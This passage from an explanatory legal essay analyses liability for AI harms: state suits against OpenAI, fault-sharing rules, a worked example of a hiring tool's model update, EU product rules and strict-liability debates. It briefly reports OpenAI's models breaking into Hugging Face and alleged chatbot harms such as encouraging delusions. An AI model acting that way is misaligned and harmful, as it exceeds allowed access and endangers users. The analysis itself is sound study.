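Article 18 would not have applied to a user in Canada, and it is unclear how far the Act treats a chatbot as a hosting service. A chatbot stores what users type, but it also writes the answers. The hosting exemption covers only material that users provide, so a company would have a weak case for applying the exemption to its chatbot's own advice. Article 18 is still a useful model for handling what users type, because it requires a company to act on what it finds without making it search everybody's messages.

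### The attorney-general suits

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Florida had sued the company in June. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) describes Florida's suit as the first by a state against OpenAI.

The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have to show what OpenAI knew about one user, but the states mainly allege that it told the public its products were safe when they were not. General knowledge of the dangers matters a great deal for that charge, although it was not enough by itself in *Viacom*. The alleged harms include encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and assisting or failing to discourage violence and suicide (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). OpenAI says its protections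 for young users lead the industry.

The states cite several whistleblowers and other insiders as evidence that OpenAI should have known about the dangers. They also cite the company's admissions about the Hugging Face incident, and Iowa has added a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. These remain allegations, and an insider's warning does not prove that the insider was right. The dates of the warnings will also matter. A warning that reached OpenAI's managers in May could make a safety claim published in June misleading, but it could not show what the company knew when it made the same claim in April.

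## How responsibility is divided among the parties

When several parties were careless about the same fault, when each should have known about it also affects how much each has to pay. The model's developer, the tool's supplier and the deployer could each have gained constructive knowledge on a different date, and some people may have suffered losses before any of them had it.

### Sharing the loss

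Under comparative fault, a court expresses each party's responsibility as a percentage. If a woman loses $10,000 and a jury finds her 30 per cent responsible, she recovers $7,000. California and New York would let her recover something even if she were 90 per cent responsible. Most other American states give her nothing once her share reaches or passes half, depending on the state, and in a few, including Alabama and Virginia, almost any fault of her own defeats a negligence claim. A rejected job applicant rarely has to worry about this, because applying for a job is not careless, but somebody who gave an AI agent blanket authority to sign contracts might have to.

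Juries also divide fault among defendants. Suppose a jury finds the supplier of a screening tool 70 per cent responsible for a $10,000 loss and the employer 30 per cent. Under several liability, each owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the injured person can collect the full $10,000 from either company, and the one that pays can then ask the other for its share. If the supplier has gone bankrupt, the injured person gets $3,000 from the employer under several liability and $10,000 under joint and several liability.

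American states use different rules. California makes defendants jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but only severally liable for pain and suffering. In the Florida Autopilot crash case, Tesla owed only its 33 per cent share of the compensation.

Joint and several liability can be harsh on a hospital that was 5 per cent at fault and has to pay everyone else's share. The alternative is that the patient, who was not at fault, goes without that money. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has drafted a model state law that would allow joint and several liability among everyone in a harmful frontier model's supply chain. The developer would count as the manufacturer unless a third party had substantially altered the model, so lawyers would probably argue about how much retraining counts as substantial.

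### What a contract can change

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. The employer might ask the supplier to cover claims by rejected applicants, while the supplier might ask the employer to cover claims that result from misusing the tool. The applicants never signed the contract, so they can still sue either company.

The supplier's promise to indemnify the employer may cover little of the loss, because software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability at the fees for the previous twelve months. If the employer pays $50,000 a year and owes applicants $536,000, a capped indemnity covers less than a tenth of that. The AI LEAD Act, a bill posted by the Senate Judiciary Committee, includes a title on unconscionable limits on liability. Colorado's new law already prevents developers and deployers from using a contract to pass on liability for their own discrimination.

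Contracts can also specify who must tell whom about a change. A supplier might promise ten days' warning of a new model, or the contract might treat a post on the supplier's changelog as notice. In the second case, the employer counts as informed in any dispute with the supplier, even if none of its staff read the post. Indemnities usually require prompt notice of a claim, and an employer that reports late can lose some or all of its cover.

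In American sales law, the Uniform Commercial Code requires a buyer who discovers a breach, or should have discovered it, to tell the seller within a reasonable time or lose any remedy. The rule covers goods, and whether it applies to rented software is uncertain. If a court did apply it, an employer that never tested its tool could lose its claim against the supplier as well as its defence against the applicants.

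### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

In a 1970 book on accident law, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that whoever can avoid accidents most cheaply should bear their cost. *Liability Rules and Standards*, from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, similarly asks whether some parties should bear more responsibility for AI because they are better able to identify and reduce the risks.

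For a change of model, the supplier is usually the cheapest avoider. Suppose it supplies 200 employers, and each would have to spend four hours a day for 23 days reviewing rejections. At $40 an hour, the reviews would cost each employer $3,680, or $736,000 in total. A thorough test by the supplier might cost $20,000.

Who should be responsible for drift depends on its cause. If an employer's clerks move from filing to telephone work, the employer knows at once, but the tool's supplier may never hear of it. The employer is also better placed to stop a manager from using the tool to choose whom to dismiss. Assigning duties by type of problem therefore makes more sense than looking for one party to prevent them all.

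It can be worth giving two parties a duty to catch the same type of problem. If the supplier's test misses one fault in five and the employer's check independently misses one in five, only one fault in 25 will get past both. Making only the supplier responsible would save the cost of the employer's check but let through five times as many faults.

### A fault that lasts 90 days

Suppose the employer's tool rejects 200 people a day, and on day 0 the supplier replaces the model. Wrongful rejections rise from 2 to 4 per cent of rejections, or four extra a day. The supplier can pool reviews from ten customers and should know of the increase by day 3. The employer reviews 50 rejections a day and should know by day 23, as calculated earlier. Nobody acts until day 90, when the supplier fixes the fault. By then there have been 360 extra wrongful rejections.

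The table assumes that each of these costs the applicant $5,000, that the law allows claims for such losses, and that a jury assigns 60 per cent of the fault to the supplier and 40 per cent to the employer once both should have known.

| Period | Extra wrongful rejections | Who should have known | Result under negligence | Result if the supplier is strictly liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days 0–3 | 12 | Nobody | Applicants bear $60,000 | Supplier pays $60,000 |
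| Days 3–23 | 80 | Supplier | Supplier pays $400,000 | Supplier pays $400,000 |
| Days 23–90 | 268 | Supplier and employer | Supplier pays $804,000 and employer $536,000 | Supplier pays $1.34 million and may recover $536,000 from employer |

Strict liability makes a party pay even if it took reasonable care. Here it changes the result for only 12 of the 360 applicants, because the fault was large enough for a careful supplier to find quickly.

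It matters more for small faults. If wrongful rejections rose from 2 to 2.5 per cent, there would be one extra a day, or 90 in all. By the earlier calculation, the employer would need 276 days to detect the rise, so it would never be at fault. The supplier, with 500 reviewed cases a day, would need 28 days. Under negligence, 28 of the 90 applicants would get nothing.

The dates depend on what a court expects of a careful company. If the supplier should have run a test before release that would have found the fault, it is negligent from day 0 and owes compensation to the first 12 applicants too. If a careful supplier would need five more days to restore the old model, another 20 applicants go uncompensated under negligence.

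The supplier's bankruptcy could matter much more than any of this. If the supplier goes bankrupt and joint and several liability applies, the 268 applicants can collect their full damages from the employer. The 80 who lost out between days 3 and 23 get nothing, because the employer was not yet at fault.

Strict liability also leaves a problem of proof. After the change, the tool wrongly rejects eight people a day, but the old model would have wrongly rejected four. An applicant who knows only that her rejection was wrong can therefore show a 50 per cent chance that the new model caused it. That falls just short of the civil standard of proof, so all 720 wrongly rejected applicants could lose. If somebody has kept the old model and the applications, an investigator can run the applications through it and identify who would have got through. Keeping the old model could help these applicants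 far more than changing the liability rule.

### How a warning changes the result

If the supplier tells the employer on day 3 that the new model rejects too many good applicants, the employer has actual knowledge that day. The employer can then have recruiters make the decisions until the supplier fixes the model. This limits the extra wrongful rejections to 12 instead of 360 and prevents $1.74 million in losses.

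Suppose instead that the employer files the email away and keeps using the tool. The employer is then at fault from day 3 instead of day 23, and shares responsibility for 348 rejections instead of 268. A jury would probably also assign it a larger percentage of the fault, because ignoring a clear warning is worse than failing to take a sample. At 70 per cent, the employer would owe about $1.22 million.

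The supplier would still owe the rest, since it left the model running for 87 days after learning it was faulty. Ayres and Balkin (2024) similarly argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that a warning does not excuse a failure to take reasonable care in design.

Even if the supplier says on day 0 only that the model has changed, the employer has a reason to check more than usual. An employer that already has a well-established old error rate needs about 500 new cases to detect the fault, which would take about three days if it reviewed all 200 daily rejections. The review would take roughly 50 hours of recruiters' time, or $2,000 at $40 an hour. Compared with finding the fault on day 23, it would prevent 80 wrongful rejections, worth $400,000. The review would be worthwhile even if only one update in a hundred were this bad.

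If the supplier says nothing, the employer has a good excuse for missing the fault during the first 23 days but a poor one afterwards, because its ordinary sampling would have found the fault by then.

A warning can also go from the employer to the supplier. Once one employer reports that its recruiters keep reinstating good applicants, the supplier has reason to check for the same fault at its other nine customers. If they are all the same size as the first, another 36 people miss out on a fair decision each day the supplier delays. An employer that finds the fault, stops using the tool and tells nobody has protected its own applicants, and ordinary negligence law would probably not make it liable to other employers' applicants. Contracts can require customers to report faults, as the EU's AI Act will for risks in high-risk systems.

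### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules still govern older ones. Software counts as a product, even when customers rent it over the internet, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

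Under the directive, individuals can claim compensation for death, injury (including medically recognised harm to mental health), damage to private property and the loss of private data. A patient whose cancer the hospital's X-ray tool missed after an update could have a claim. The 360 job applicants would not, because purely financial loss and discrimination are not enough on their own.

Under the old rules, a manufacturer could often avoid liability by showing that the product was sound when it left the factory. Under the new directive, a manufacturer that can still control the product through software updates generally remains responsible for defects those updates introduce and for failing to supply an update needed for safety. A model that runs on the supplier's servers may therefore stay under the supplier's control for as long as the hospital uses it.

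What people knew, or could have known, still matters a little. A manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although EU countries have some freedom to remove this defence. A court considers the most advanced knowledge available to anyone, which is a stricter test than asking what a careful company would have noticed. If the fault in the 90-day example had been in the X-ray tool, the defence would probably fail even for patients harmed on day 1, because methods for finding the fault already existed, even though nobody had yet had time to use them.

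A patient who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to make the manufacturer disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It makes the same presumption if:

- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction caused the harm during normal or foreseeable use

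A manufacturer that leaves out a logging function the law requires can be breaking a safety rule, so it may gain little by keeping no records. A court can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the harm, if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or the link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

If the X-ray tool contains another company's defective model, both companies are jointly and severally liable to the patient. The hospital's failure to monitor the tool doesn't reduce what they owe her, although they may be able to recover part of it from the hospital. Her own carelessness can reduce the award.

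The EU had also planned a directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the case for trying again. The job applicants are in one of those gaps, so they would have to rely on discrimination law or national rules about fault.

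### Can a company blame the AI?

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The supplier in the 90-day example couldn't defend itself by saying the model had learned on its own to reject good applicants.

AB 316 leaves most other defences available. A defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or show that someone else was at fault. The supplier could say that no reasonable test would have revealed the problem before day 3, and the employer could say that the supplier never warned it. The law doesn't create strict liability, and the first 12 applicants would still get nothing under negligence.

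Three members of the House of Representatives have published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, which might go further. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If the final text requires no proof of fault, such a law would have made OpenAI liable to Hugging Face from the moment OpenAI's models broke in, whatever its staff had understood about the earlier alerts.

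It is less clear whether the clause would cover the job applicants, because the employer asked the tool to reject people and so intended the rejections, even if it did not intend the mistakes. Most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the sponsors describe the bill as a floor that states could build on, so California could keep AB 316.

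Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would also make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, told Congress that existing liability law will work well in some respects, but courts decide one case at a time and may adapt slowly.

### Should judges relax foreseeability?

AB 316 lets developers keep arguing that a harm was unforeseeable. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) wants American courts to restrict that argument when an autonomous AI agent injures someone. In one of Abungu's examples, a hospital agent that schedules operations wrongly gives a heart patient low priority, and the patient dies. The developer might say that nobody could have predicted this sequence of decisions.

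Abungu replies that the developer chose to build a system whose decisions are hard to predict or explain, often because it performed better, and should not benefit from this. In states where a duty of care depends heavily on foreseeability, judges should ask only whether a broad category of harm was foreseeable, such as physical injury from a malfunction. They should still examine the detailed facts when deciding whether the developer was careless and whether the injury was too remote.

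The argument depends on developers having had a choice. Some probably could have used a simpler model for a narrow task such as scheduling. It is much less obvious that anyone could build a fully explainable general-purpose agent that is as capable as a less explainable one. Even if no one could, the developer still chose to release the agent and set its permissions, and those choices are enough to justify a duty of care.

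Abungu's reform would get more cases to a jury but would rarely change the date of constructive knowledge, because even once there is a duty, the injured person still has to show what a careful developer would have noticed and when. The proposal covers only personal injury, so it could help the heart patient's family but not the job applicants.

Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* also proposes keeping negligence, with two changes. First, developers would owe a duty to avoid economic or emotional harm when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. Second, a malfunction rule would let injured people reach a jury without separately proving carelessness if the model did something like a crime or an intentional tort, or clearly failed to perform as safely as people could legitimately expect.

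These changes would help most with dramatic failures. If an agent empties a customer's bank account, the customer shouldn't need to find out which test the developer skipped. The screening tool is a harder case. It wrongly rejected some people before the update too, and no single rejection looks like a malfunction, so the fault appears only when somebody compares the error rates. Honestly misjudging a CV is also not much like serious wrongdoing, although rejecting women because they are women might be.

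### When it pays not to look

Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that ordinary people cannot reliably foresee what an AI system will do. People predict one another partly because they share a biology and many experiences, and they wrongly extend the same expectations to software that sounds human. The developer could learn more by testing, but it has little incentive to do so because the results might be used against it in court.

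Suppose one update in ten has a fault like the one in the 90-day example, and the supplier can run a $20,000 test that always finds it. If the supplier tests, it fixes any fault on day 3 and pays the first 12 applicants a total of $60,000. The average cost is $20,000 + 0.1 × $60,000 = $26,000 per update. If it doesn't test, each fault causes $1.8 million in losses, an average of $180,000 per update, but the supplier pays only if the applicants discover the fault and prove their case.

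If a supplier has a 10 per cent chance of having to pay for a fault it didn't test for, skipping the test costs it an average of $18,000. That is less than the cost of the test, so a purely selfish supplier would skip it. Once the chance exceeds about 14 per cent, testing is cheaper. The paradox is therefore real, but disclosure orders and presumptions of defect, like those in the EU directive, can help avoid it by raising the chance that the supplier will have to pay.

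Rane proposes that regulators require testing and publication of the results, and that courts judge each party by what it could foresee and how responsibly it acted. Developers could rebut presumptions against them with published analyses of a model's behaviour and independent tests on realistic uses. In cases of drift, the analyses and tests would have to cover the current version of the model.

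Rane's view of human foresight also excuses deployers less than it might seem to. An employer can notice that its recruiters are reinstating twice as many applicants as last month just by counting reinstatements, without having to predict how the model will behave.

### Employers, hospitals and their AI agents

Ayres and Balkin demand more of organisations that use AI. Many legal rules depend on what somebody intended or knew, but today's AI systems have no intentions in the human sense. If courts applied those rules literally, a company could avoid liability by giving a task to software. Ayres and Balkin would instead hold the people and companies behind the software to objective standards, such as reasonable care, and would not lower their duty because an AI agent has replaced a human one.

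Under a constructive knowledge standard, an employer that would have noticed a human recruiter rejecting twice as many good applicants can't excuse itself by saying that it didn't understand the model. Each company in the supply chain would have duties suited to its role, and designers would have to keep updating their systems as new problems appeared.

Comparing AI with people sets only a minimum standard. Suppose human recruiters wrongly reject 5 per cent of applicants, and a hiring tool's error rate rises from 2 to 4 per cent. If the employer could easily get back to 2 per cent by asking for the old model, a careful employer would do so, even though the tool still makes fewer errors than the recruiters.

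In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) doubts that monitoring will work as well for AI agents as it does for human ones. An employer usually controls a human agent with incentives, supervision and penalties. These may fail when software very quickly makes enormous numbers of decisions that nobody can interpret. Kolt therefore calls for new technical and legal infrastructure, including ways to make agents' activities more visible.

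Scale can also make drift easier to detect. If an agent handles 10,000 tasks an hour and its error rate rises from 2 to 4 per cent, software that can check each result needs 1,140 cases to detect the rise, which takes about seven minutes. But people respond slowly. If a manager deals with the alarm a day later, the agent will have made 4,800 extra mistakes, so a careful deployer would let the alarm pause the agent automatically.

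Kolt's concern is much harder to answer for tasks whose results nobody can check automatically. A deployer might take every reasonable precaution and still not learn that the system had drifted, and under a negligence rule the victims would then bear the loss.

### The argument over strict liability

One argument for strict liability is that those victims would no longer have to reconstruct which test a company should have run and what it would have shown. Companies would also have less to gain by remaining ignorant. In the 90-day example, each day of delay would cost the supplier $20,000 whether or not anyone could prove that it should have known, so a supplier that expected to pay would have good reason to look for the fault on day 1.

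The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes strict liability for frontier developers whose models cause catastrophic harm. It compares advanced AI to blasting and other activities that the law treats as abnormally dangerous, and argues that the public can't trust the most powerful companies to take reasonable care. It also argues that the losses from a single failure could exceed what any victim, deployer or insurer can absorb. Losses that large are a good reason to make developers more careful, but they may also be more than developers can pay.

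Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability gives too little weight to benefits that go to other people. Suppose a medical chatbot produces $10 million in benefits, of which the developer receives $2 million, and causes $3 million in harm that no reasonable precaution would prevent. A strictly liable developer would lose $1 million and withdraw the chatbot, even though society gains $7 million from it. Under negligence, a careful developer could keep offering it, but the injured patients would bear the $3 million in harm while others benefited.

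Strict liability can be the better rule when the numbers are different. If the same chatbot produced total benefits of only $2.5 million, with the developer still receiving $2 million, society would be better off without it. Negligence law might not stop the developer, because courts usually ask whether a company carried out an activity carefully, and seldom whether it should have done so at all.

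Strict liability could also make deployers less careful if they expected the supplier to pay for everything. Letting the supplier recover the employer's share, as in the 90-day example, gives the employer some reason to stay careful. A court must then decide when the employer should have known, so constructive knowledge becomes an issue again after the applicants have been paid.

Product liability also needs a definition of a defect. This is usually easy for a car whose brakes fail, but a court would have to decide whether a screening tool with a 4 per cent error rate is defective when 2 per cent was acceptable and human recruiters make errors 5 per cent of the time. The dispute would be less about what the supplier should have known and more about how many mistakes customers should expect.

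These problems are less serious when a supplier's own update causes bodily injury, because the supplier chose when to make the change, can usually test it most cheaply, and can spread the cost of injuries across its customers. Strict liability is harder to justify for an employer that was misled about a change, or for a developer whose customer secretly used the model for a dangerous purpose.

Ramakrishnan warns that neither rule will make developers investigate and disclose enough, because new information about a risk can still increase what they have to pay. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to check that developers are studying and reducing the risks before anyone gets hurt. In the 90-day example, an inspector who required testing of every new model could have found the fault by day 3, before 348 of the 360 applicants lost out.
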